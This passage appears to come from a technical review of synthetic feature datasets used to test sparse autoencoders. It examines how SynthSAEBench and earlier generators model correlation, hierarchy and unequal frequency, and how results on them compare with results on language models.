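| Generator | Features | Frequencies | Correlation | Hierarchy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Twice as many as dimensions | Exponential decay | Correlated Gaussian | None | Test whether SAEs recover features |
| Jermyn and colleagues | 512 in 64 dimensions | Equal, or a power law with exponent 1.1 | None | None | Make each neuron respond to one feature |
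| Marks and colleagues | 512 in 256 dimensions | Exponential decay | 12 groups | None | Make SAEs agree with one another |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 in 8 dimensions | Equal, or Zipf with exponent 1 | None intended | None | Compare encoders |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 in 20 dimensions | Set by the tree | Set by the tree | One tree | Test Matryoshka SAEs |
| *Position* | 800 in 10 clusters | Zipf across clusters, exponent 1 | One cluster active at a time | None | Compare training runs |
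| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | Equal, or log-uniform | None | None | Check SAEs against known features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 dimensions | Zipf, exponent 0.5 | Low-rank Gaussian | 128 trees | Standard benchmark |

Most of these generators are small, and only the last has both a hierarchy and correlations outside it. Their results are also hard to compare, because "correlated" and "unequal" mean something different in each.

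### Different kinds of correlation

Conjecture's generator starts with a vector of correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each feature. It applies the normal cumulative distribution function to each number, which gives a value between 0 and 1. It then makes these values decay with the feature's index and rescales them so that the right number of features is active on average. Each result is the probability that a feature is present, and a separate random draw decides whether it is. The features are correlated only if the generator draws a new Gaussian vector for each sample, since reusing one vector would only set how often each feature appears.

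The separate draw weakens the correlation considerably. Suppose each feature's probability is a constant times its own u. Even if two features always had the same u, they would fire together only 4/3 times as often as independent features, because the average of u² is 1/3 and the square of the average of u is 1/4. This is far below the factor of 15 in the earlier example of two French features in a multilingual corpus.

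In the 800-feature generator from *Position*, every sample takes eight features from a single cluster of 80, so features in different clusters never fire together. Features in the same cluster fire together more often than independence predicts, about 26 times as often in the rarest cluster and 2.6 times as often in the most common one. *Position* uses the clusters to study unequal frequency, but they also create strong correlations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and correlation.

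Marks and colleagues also describe choosing one group at random and activating three features in it. But they report 36 active features per sample and set their SAEs to the same number, which would make sense if three features were active in each of the 12 groups. The two descriptions imply opposite correlations between features in the same group. If only one group is active, two of its features fire together about eight times as often as independent features would. If every group always has exactly three active features, two features in the same group fire together about 30% less often than independent ones.

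Fixing the number of active features also makes features anticorrelated in small datasets without groups. In the main experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, exactly three of 16 features are active in every sample. Any two features fire together in 2.5% of samples, while independence would predict 3.5%. The features are therefore mildly anticorrelated, although the paper lists uncorrelated features as a limitation. With 36 active features out of 512 and no groups, any two would fire together less than 3% less often than independence predicts.

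### Different kinds of unequal frequency

Feature frequencies can also be much more equal than the weights used to generate them. Marks and colleagues multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step down a list of 512 features, so the first feature has about 170 times the weight of the last. But the generator uses these weights only to choose features within a group, and each group contains neighbouring features from the list. If all the groups are equally likely, the most common feature in a group is only about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the rarest.

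Jermyn and colleagues draw feature frequencies from a power law with an exponent of 1.1, close to the estimates for SAE latents. This can't be combined exactly with their default of eight active features per sample, because the most common feature would need a probability of about 1.5. The power-law data must therefore be sparser or depart from the power law for the most common features. Their main conclusions held for both equal and power-law frequencies, but with the power law, the number of neurons that respond to one feature kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and barely change the loss.

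In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues repeat their experiments with a Zipf distribution, which makes some features more common and stronger than others. They call this a hierarchical structure, but they don't mean that one feature implies another. When a method had to learn both the directions and the activations, its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.5 to 0.6 with Zipfian data, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 with equal frequencies. When the researchers supplied the true activations during training, the Zipfian data gave higher scores. Both frequency and strength changed, so we can't tell which caused these differences.

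*Position* reports that an SAE with 80 latents, trained on the 800 clustered features, divided its latents among the clusters roughly in proportion to each cluster's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common cluster, which supplies 34% of samples, gets 47% of the latents, or about 38, and the rarest, which supplies 3.4%, gets only one or two. Each cluster has 80 features, so even the most common cluster has fewer latents than features.

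The paper also describes a longer-tailed version with 50,000 clusters. A cluster's frequency falls as rank^-1.05 up to rank 40,000 and as rank^-30 after that, so the last cluster is about 800 times rarer than the one at rank 40,000. The paper gives the number of features in this version as 400,000 in the text but 5,000 in the caption of the results figure.

Different scoring methods make comparison harder still. Conjecture scores an SAE by finding the most similar latent for each true feature, and the same latent can count for several features. MCC requires a one-to-one matching, so it would usually give the same SAE a lower score. Conjecture's code is also proprietary, so others could not build on the experiment until *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* published a new version.

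### How SynthSAEBench draws a sample

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly to replace such one-off datasets. Researchers can download a fixed version to test their SAEs on the same features, or change the settings to see which ones affect the results. The generator gives each feature i a firing probability pᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. It then draws each sample in six steps.

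The first step decides which features are candidates to fire. The generator draws a Gaussian number gᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1 for each feature, and the feature becomes a candidate if gᵢ is above the threshold

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For example, a feature with a probability of 10% has a threshold of 1.28, because a Gaussian number exceeds 1.28 in 10% of draws. If the Gaussian numbers are correlated, the features are too, but each keeps its own frequency. Statisticians call this method a Gaussian copula. Unlike Conjecture's generator, it has no further random draw to weaken the correlation.

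With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairwise correlations to specify. The generator avoids this by using a small number r of hidden factors that all the features share:

gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖεₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

Here εₖ is the value of factor k in this sample, Fᵢₖ is how strongly feature i depends on it, and ηᵢ is noise that belongs to feature i alone. The factors and the noise are all independent and Gaussian. Setting δᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Fᵢₖ² keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1. The correlation between gᵢ and gⱼ is then Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ. Each Fᵢₖ is a random Gaussian number times a scale s. The matrix of these correlations is called a low-rank correlation matrix, and r is its rank.

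In the second step, each candidate gets a strength ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ), where ξᵢ is another Gaussian number and μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's own mean and standard deviation. The third step sets a child's strength to zero if its parent is inactive. In the fourth step, if several children of the same parent are still active, the generator keeps one at random and removes the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "dog" and "bird", which are both animals but can't describe the same animal.

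The fifth step scales each remaining child by its parent's strength:

c_child ← c_child × c_parent / μ̄_parent

where μ̄_parent is the parent's mean strength. A child is therefore stronger than usual when its parent is. The last step adds the directions together, weighted by strength, along with a constant vector b:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

The third and fourth steps would make children much rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities before setting the thresholds. It divides a child's intended probability by its parent's, then multiplies the result by

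1 + Σⱼ pⱼ / p_parent

where the sum is over the child's siblings. The division allows for the samples in which the parent is absent, and the second factor allows for those in which a sibling wins.

### One sample by hand

Suppose "animal" is a parent with two exclusive children, "dog" and "bird", and "question" is a feature outside the tree that marks text as part of a question. The intended firing probabilities are 20% for "animal", 6% for "dog", 4% for "bird" and 10% for "question". The corrected probability is (0.06/0.20) × (1 + 0.04/0.20) = 0.36 for "dog" and (0.04/0.20) × (1 + 0.06/0.20) = 0.26 for "bird".

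To keep the example short, it has only one hidden factor, whose value in this sample is 1.2.

| | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Bird" | "Question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended probability | 20% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Corrected probability | 20% | 36% | 26% | 10% |
| Threshold τ | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Dependence on the factor, F | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Own noise, η | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
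| Gaussian value, g | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| After gating and exclusion | 5.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.9 |
| After scaling by the parent | 5.5 | 4.73 | 0 | 4.9 |

For "animal", g is 0.5 × 1.2 + √0.75 × 0.6 = 1.12, which is above its threshold. All four features pass, but "dog" and "bird" can't both fire, and here the random choice favours "dog". "Animal" has a mean strength of 5, so its strength of 5.5 increases that of "dog" by 10%. The activation is

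a = 5.5 d_animal + 4.73 d_dog + 4.9 d_question + b

The shared factor makes "animal" and "question" fire together in this sample. Without it, their Gaussian values would be just their noise, 0.6 and 1.1, which are both below their thresholds. "Dog" and "bird" would then also be inactive, whatever their own values.

The correction for exclusion is approximate. If we ignore the weak correlations, "dog" passes its threshold in 36% of the samples with "animal" and is excluded by "bird" in half of those where both pass. It therefore fires in 6.3% of all samples, slightly more than the intended 6%, and "bird" fires in 4.3% instead of 4%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the correction also ignores correlations and the combined effects of several levels. In the standard benchmark, however, exclusion causes a much larger error in the opposite direction.

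### The standard settings

| Setting | Standard version |
|---|---|
| Size | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions |
| Intended firing probabilities | Zipf with exponent 0.5, from 40% down to 0.05% |
| Average number of active features (L0) | About 34 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees with four exclusive children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Mean strength | From 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest |
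| Standard deviation of strength | Varies by feature, about 0.6 on average |

Each tree has 1 root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so the 128 trees contain 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 16,384 features partly for speed. On one high-end GPU, the generator produces about 300,000 samples a second at that size, but only 7,000 with a million features. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect a language model to have more features than its SAE has latents. Under these settings, the activations have an average length of 28, like those at layer 10 of Pythia-160m.

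### How strong the correlations are

The rank and scale determine how strongly features are correlated. Each Fᵢₖ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the product FᵢₖFⱼₖ has a standard deviation of 0.1², or 0.01. The correlation between two features' Gaussian values is the sum of 25 such products, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

√25 × 0.1² = 0.05

About two thirds of pairs therefore have a correlation between −0.05 and 0.05, and about one in 10,000 should be above 0.2. The next table shows how this affects how often two features fire together when they have equal firing probabilities and no parents. A value of 1 means they fire together as often as independent features would.

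| Firing probability of each | Correlation −0.05 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 1.41 | 1.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 1.72 | 2.83 |

These correlations are weak compared with those that a shared topic or language can produce. To fire together 15 times as often as they would if they were independent, the two French features would need a Gaussian correlation of nearly 0.5, about ten standard deviations above the average in SynthSAEBench. The generator also produces no tight clusters of features like the months of the year, because it draws every feature's factors the same way.

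The pairwise figures somewhat understate the dependence. On average, the 25 factors together account for a quarter of the variance of each Gaussian value (25 × 0.1² = 0.25). A change in one factor makes thousands of features slightly more likely to fire and thousands of others slightly less likely. A text's topic has a similar effect, but it usually changes the probability of relatively few features by a large amount.

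The correlation in Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* also applies to roots and features outside the trees. The configuration code in the documentation sets one low-rank correlation for the whole model, with no exception for these features. In the paper, F has a row for each of the 16,384 features, and the generator applies the hierarchy only after it has compared the correlated Gaussian values with their thresholds. Two roots are therefore usually correlated, but so weakly that treating them as independent would often be a good approximation.

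Raising the scale can't make the generator's typical correlations much stronger. If the factors would explain more than 99% of any feature's variance, the generator shrinks the whole matrix F until they no longer do. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, the most extreme feature should reach this limit at a scale of about 0.13. Any larger scale gives the same correlations, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested scales up to 0.25 and saw only modest effects on SAEs, but under their formula, the upper half of that range adds no correlation.

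They also varied the rank from 1 to 100 at a scale of 0.075. They expected this to change the pattern of the correlations but not their strength, and it had a negligible effect on SAEs. However, the same formula implies that the standard deviation rose from about 0.006 to 0.056. Even the highest value is small, so neither test shows how an SAE would perform on features as strongly correlated as some in text.

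### How exclusion changes the frequencies

The intended firing probabilities can't all hold in the standard version. At most one child can fire with each parent, so the four children's probabilities can't sum to more than the parent's. But a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5 falls slowly, so in most families the children's intended probabilities add up to more than that.

A pure power law with this exponent would make the first feature 128 times as common as the last, but the limits of 40% and 0.05% differ by a factor of 800, so the generator must stretch the curve. The next table gives the average number of active features at each level, assuming that the generator stretches the curve linearly and assigns the most common features to the roots, the next most common to their children, and so on.

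| Level | Features | Intended | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Children | 512 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 16,384 | 59 | 34 |

The total matches the published L0 of 34. The same calculation gives about 25 active features among the 4,096 with the highest intended frequencies, which also matches the documentation. The assumptions therefore seem right, and exclusion removes more than 40% of the intended activity. Grandchildren fire less than half as often as intended, and great-grandchildren fire about a third as often as intended.

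This happens to bring the frequencies closer to those of SAE latents. Under the intended probabilities, the hundredth feature in the list is 27 times as common as the ten-thousandth. After exclusion the ratio is about 76, which is closer to the 90 on Ayonrinde's curve. But even the rarest features fire about once in 2,000 samples, or roughly 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. The benchmark therefore has no features as rare as some of the concepts that Anthropic's researchers looked for in Claude 3 Sonnet, which occurred less than once in ten million tokens.

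Exclusion has a less helpful effect on the hierarchy. Because the generator raises the children's probabilities so much, at least one child nearly always passes its threshold when the parent is active. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the 2,688 parents occur with at least one child more than 95% of the time. In language, we expect general properties to occur alone much more often, since most mentions of a dog don't specify the breed.

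This makes many parents similar to "punctuation" in the earlier example, where activations alone couldn't show the parent's direction when strengths didn't vary. Strengths do vary in SynthSAEBench, but usually by only about 13% of their mean, and scaling makes the child's strength rise and fall with the parent's. An SAE that learns one latent for "animal and dog" and another for "animal and bird" would therefore lose little accuracy, but it would score badly against the generator's list of features. How wrong such an SAE is depends on whether the language model uses the parent's direction, and SynthSAEBench includes no model that could use it.

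### Directions that ignore relationships

In the generator, correlation and hierarchy affect only when features fire and how strongly. The generator draws feature directions at random, then adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce the overlap between all pairs. As a result, the direction for "dog" is no closer to the one for "animal" than to the one for "question", and common features are no better separated from other features than rare ones are.

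With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. Total interference also depends on how many features are active at once, so a language model with the same overlap could have more or less of it. With 34 active features of equal strength, the other 33 add noise to each one's readout of about √(33/768), or 0.21 of a feature's strength. This is about half the noise in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

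SynthSAEBench doesn't model any feature geometry beyond random overlap, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Trained networks may arrange features differently. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues, correlated features often ended up close together. If the same happens in language models, the interference between their features won't resemble random noise, and SynthSAEBench can't reproduce it.

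Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and superposition. Researchers can change most of these settings. For example, they can allow some siblings to fire together, which would leave more of the intended frequencies intact, or lower the children's frequencies so that parents occur alone more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the root, which puts all but 128 of the features in trees. Other changes would need a different generator. Each feature has at most one parent, so a feature for Albert Einstein couldn't be a child of the features for scientists, famous people and Germans at once. Each sample is also independent of the last, so the data has no equivalent of a document that stays on one subject for hundreds of tokens.

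## Do results on realistic synthetic data match those on language models?

We can compare how SAEs behave on synthetic data and on language models. We can't compare a generator's settings with a language model's features, because nobody has a list of those features. If an SAE design succeeds and fails in the same ways on both, the generator has probably captured something important about the language model's features. This evidence would be most convincing if the synthetic result came first, and if a generator without correlation, hierarchy or unequal frequency gave a different result.

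### Five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on the standard version of SynthSAEBench: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, which chooses its latents one at a time. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million samples. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value.

Because they knew the true features, they could score the latents directly. They paired each latent with the feature closest to it in direction, then calculated an F1 score. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). They also calculated the MCC, which is the average cosine similarity between latents and features after the best one-to-one matching.

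Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 and MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs came in between and had nearly identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 or 25. The Matryoshka scores dropped at the lowest L0, which the researchers attribute to latents that had almost stopped firing.

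None of these SAEs detected features as well as supervised linear probes. Probes trained on the same activations, with labels for the first 4,096 features, had an average F1 of 0.974. So the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, in a form that a linear readout can extract. The scoring may account for part of the gap, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 but counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

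*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a later blog post by Chanin, reports an MCC of 0.78 for the best SAE. A latent with that cosine similarity to a feature has only about 61% of its squared length along the feature's direction. But an SAE with a quarter as many latents as features may be unable to reach an MCC of 1. When Chanin gave a decoder of this width the true feature strengths and trained only its directions, the MCC was about 0.87.

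Feature hedging can explain at least part of that limit. Suppose that whenever a parent feature fires, one of its four child features, chosen at random, fires at the same strength. If only the parent has a latent, that latent reconstructs the data best when it includes a quarter of each child's direction, which lowers its cosine similarity with the parent's direction to 0.89.

SAEs can fail even when every feature is a linear direction, as the results on SynthSAEBench show. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and how they are trained. But non-linear features, often suggested as a reason SAEs do badly on language models, could still cause further failures there.

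### Which results match

The researchers list five ways their results agree with earlier work on language models. For some of these, they cite evaluations from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. The table gives the closest evidence for each, including *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a 2025 blog post by Chanin.

| Result on SynthSAEBench | Result on language models | Source |
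|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs match features best but reconstruct poorly | Much less absorption on Gemma-2-2B, with slightly worse reconstruction | Bussmann and colleagues |
| Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but match features poorly | Best reconstruction and worst sparse probing on Gemma-2-2b | *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* |
| Latents detect features less well than supervised probes | No latent detected first letters as well as a linear probe | Chanin and colleagues' absorption study |
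| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | The same pattern for first-letter latents | Chanin and colleagues' absorption study |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly equal | Researchers regard both as leading designs | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account |

Two of these matches would be likely with almost any data, so they are weak evidence that the correlations or hierarchy are realistic. If more latents can fire, they will usually detect more of the true cases and also fire more often by mistake. Probes trained with labels should also usually beat a method trained without them.

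The results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs are more informative, because a different generator might have ranked the designs differently. Even so, the agreement covers only which design does better, not by how much. The Gemma experiment on matching pursuit compared three designs, and SynthSAEBench ranked them in the same order for reconstruction, which would happen by chance one time in six.

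Researchers also knew about all five patterns before the benchmark appeared. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin writes that he and his co-author deliberately made the benchmark difficult by including known problems such as hierarchy and correlation. The matches are therefore useful evidence that one generator can reproduce several known results together, but they aren't successful predictions.

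The match between JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs is also only partial. *Sparse but Wrong*, by the same two researchers, found that JumpReLU SAEs did better on language models when L0 was high.

### The case of matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is the best example of how the choice of synthetic data can change the verdict on an SAE. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, proposed it as a way to capture hierarchy. They started from evidence that language models represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level of a hierarchy can overlap. They call this arrangement conditional orthogonality:

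Dᵢ·Dⱼ = 0 whenever features i and j are at different levels

An ordinary SAE calculates all its latents at once from the activation. A matching pursuit SAE repeats three steps:

1. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation that it has not yet reconstructed, called the residual.
2. It adds that latent to the reconstruction, at the strength given by the residual's projection onto its direction.
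3. It subtracts this contribution from the residual.

After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the latent the SAE just used. So if a parent and child have perpendicular directions, subtracting the parent leaves the child's part of the activation intact.

The procedure can also undo interference. In the earlier example with rock, paper and scissors at 120 degrees, a sample containing both rock and paper at strength 1 gave a readout of only 1/2 for each. For a matching pursuit encoder with the correct three directions, rock and paper tie in the first round. Suppose it chooses rock, at strength 1/2. The projection of the residual onto paper is then 3/4, so the second round adds paper at that strength. The third round adds 3/8 to rock, for a total of 7/8. Further rounds bring both strengths closer to 1, and scissors stays at 0.

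Costa and colleagues tested several SAEs on synthetic features arranged in a tree, varying how much features at the same level overlapped. They checked whether the learned directions had the right overlaps within each level and none between levels. They report that only the matching pursuit SAE met both conditions, and that even SAEs trained with a hierarchical objective did not. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also reports that the matching pursuit SAE learned hierarchical features in small experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

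The results on a language model were less encouraging. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin compared matching pursuit, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Each had about 32,000 latents and trained on 300 million tokens, with an L0 of about 85 or 265. At both L0 levels, the matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the Matryoshka SAEs the worst. But on more than 140 sparse probing datasets, the matching pursuit SAEs scored clearly below the others, whether the classifier used one latent or 16.

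They also had much more absorption than BatchTopK SAEs, although Chanin had hoped they would reduce it. He suggests that absorption can improve reconstruction at a given L0, so a more flexible encoder can use it more. He trained only a few SAEs and describes the work as "not a rigorous analysis". But Cao and colleagues later also found good reconstruction and high absorption on GPT-2 small, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of his setup.

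SynthSAEBench let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso investigate the cause. They changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. With fewer dimensions, feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit SAEs but fell for the other four designs. The matching pursuit SAEs' MCC and F1 fell even as their explained variance rose. The researchers conclude that these SAEs use accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

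A simple calculation suggests why latents that match no feature can reduce the error more easily in a smaller space. The closest of 4,096 random directions to a random vector captures about 1.7% of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions. A matching pursuit SAE chooses the closest latent again after every subtraction, so its error can fall steadily even when its latents match no feature.

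This experiment is a good example of synthetic data explaining a known result. It would be very hard to do with a language model, because retraining the model at a different width could change its features as well as their overlap. More flexible encoders won't necessarily overfit, however. BeFOND, the model of Vafaii and colleagues, also encodes each activation in repeated steps, and it recovered features on SynthSAEBench better than the designs it was compared with.

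The different results for matching pursuit may be compatible. Costa and colleagues built a tree with perpendicular levels, which suits their encoder, whereas SynthSAEBench places parents and children in nearly random directions. Costa and colleagues also scored the geometry of the learned directions, not how reliably the latents fired. Their experiment shows that matching pursuit can recover a hierarchy with that geometry, but the evidence from Gemma and GPT-2 suggests that this advantage doesn't carry over to SAEs on language models.

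### Changing one kind of structure at a time

To see how much the results depend on the generator's settings, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several of them separately.

| Change to the data | Effect on the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 | Slightly lower F1, mixed effects on MCC, and higher explained variance except for Matryoshka |
| Deeper trees with fewer children per parent | Similar ranking of designs |
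| All firing probabilities multiplied by the same factor | Similar ranking of designs |
| Standard deviation of feature strengths from 0.5 to 10 | Higher MCC and lower F1 as the standard deviation rises |

Correlation has a small effect, in the direction expected from feature hedging. The researchers suspect that overlap and hierarchy had larger effects that hid most of it. The effect is probably also small because the correlations available in this generator are weak.

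When feature strengths varied most, L1 SAEs had the highest MCC of the five designs, although the paper's summary says that Matryoshka SAEs led on both MCC and F1 in all these tests. The researchers don't know why L1 SAEs did so well there. With that test's standard deviation of 10 and mean of about 4.5, roughly a third of the strengths would be zero and many others very small or very large. This may be unrealistic, but nobody has measured how much the strengths of true features vary in a language model.

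The frequency test doesn't show the effect of unequal frequencies, because it multiplies every feature's probability by the same factor. This changes how many features are active but is intended to keep the ratios between their frequencies the same. The paper doesn't compare the Zipf distribution with equal frequencies.

It also doesn't report a run with correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequency all switched off. Setting the correlation scale to 0 leaves the trees and unequal frequencies in place, and the deeper trees only replace one hierarchy with another. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the SAEs fail because the data is realistic or because they have too few latents for a crowded set of features.

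In the closest comparison, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on independent, equally common features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed this data much better than they recovered its features, so that pattern doesn't require realistic structure. The Matryoshka SAE had no clear advantage, which suggests that its lead on SynthSAEBench depends on hierarchy or unequal frequency. But the two datasets also differ in how crowded they are and in how many latents the SAEs have per feature.

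### Failure without correlation or hierarchy

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) includes a case with none of the three structures. The experiment comes from a research agenda by Lionel Levine on when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges a parent with its child. The data has 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of being active, so a sample has about eight active features on average when they are independent.

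Plascencia divided the features into 128 pairs and varied the fraction of pairs, γ, in which one feature (the child) could occur only with the other (the parent). At γ = 0, all features are independent and each appears in 1 in 32 samples. At γ = 1, every feature belongs to a parent-child pair. The child then has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing only when its parent does, so it appears in just 1 in 1,024 samples. Increasing γ therefore adds both hierarchy and unequal frequency.

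An L1 SAE counted as recovering the features only if each of the 256 had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge only if it was almost exactly a combination of two features. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs following the agenda's instructions, covering ten combinations of γ, sparsity penalty and number of latents. None recovered all the features or contained a merge. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster and more common method, covered all 165 combinations in the agenda and gave the same result.

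The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most latents didn't match features. Across the ten combinations, the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. With 256 random directions, the similarity would be about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the features, but not enough to identify most of them. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long barely changed their scores.

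Nesting made little difference. The highest average share of features recovered in any combination was 4.6% at γ = 0 and 4.5% at γ = 1. In the slower experiments with the strongest penalty, the median similarity fell from 0.58 with no nesting to 0.47 when every feature was in a nested pair, but the change in frequency could explain some or all of that decline.

These SAEs weren't very sparse, which limits the comparison with language models. On average, 75 to 123 of their 256 latents were active per sample, although some of these activations may have been tiny. The data had only 64 dimensions, so the SAEs could reconstruct it accurately with many different sets of directions. The SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B averaged 40 active latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

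A stronger penalty didn't solve the problem in this experiment. The features matched best at a penalty of 0.003. At 0.01, more latents were active and the match was worse. A design that directly limits the number of active latents might do better. Plascencia used only L1 SAEs and suggests testing other designs.

The lack of merges is surprising because theory predicts them for two nested features, and smaller toy experiments found absorption. Plascencia points out that the theory concerns the best possible solution for two features, whereas these SAEs had 256 features to learn and a simple encoder. The criterion for a merge is also strict, so a latent that combined a parent and child with small parts of other features wouldn't count.

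Absorption occurs in SAEs on language models, so an experiment that includes hierarchy but produces no merges may be less like language models than a simpler experiment that produces them. It is still useful as a warning about SynthSAEBench's missing baseline, because it shows that L1 SAEs can fail badly even when all features are independent and equally common.

### Using synthetic features to test the tests

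To compare synthetic results with language models, researchers need tests that work on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check sparse probing and two other tests from SAEBench:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one concept and checks whether the detection of related concepts is unaffected.
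- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on two properties that always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the latents for one property and checks whether the classifier gets better at detecting the other.

Chanin made synthetic versions of these tests and applied them to 35 SAEs, covering the same five designs at seven L0 values. A good test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does. He measured this agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

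Sparse probing scores tracked MCC reasonably well, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the SAE should have learned, depending on the number of latents used. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a high probing score doesn't mean that an SAE has learned accurate feature directions.

SCR did worse. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs with ten latents removed. With 500 removed, SAEs with a higher MCC tended to score lower.

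He also tracked the real versions of the tests while training four SAEs on Gemma-2-2b. Assuming the SAEs improve during training, their scores on a good test should rise. The table compares these results with the synthetic ones.

| Test | Latents removed | Correlation with MCC on synthetic data | Score during training on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | Falls for all four |
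| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | Rises for all four |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | Falls for all four |

Results on synthetic data and language models agree that SCR is unreliable when it removes many latents, but they disagree about TPP. On synthetic data, TPP tracks MCC better when it removes 500 latents than when it removes ten, though its correlation with F1 is negative in both cases. On Gemma, its score falls during training when it removes 500 latents and rises when it removes ten. Chanin recommends using neither test, which seems reasonable, but the synthetic results don't correctly predict which version of TPP fails on Gemma.

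Chanin's audit also gives us reason to put less weight on some of Bussmann and colleagues' evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, namely the results of tests that remove one concept's latents and check the effect on other concepts. The audit didn't cover the absorption test, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption.

How good a test looks can depend on how the synthetic data is generated. Chanin repeated the comparison on versions of SynthSAEBench with different firing probabilities or more variable feature strengths. For SCR with ten latents removed, the correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10, when features fired 1.5 times as often, to 0.90, when strengths varied more. He attributes this to the change in data, but each version had only five trained SAEs. With so few, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the exact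 figures are not very reliable.

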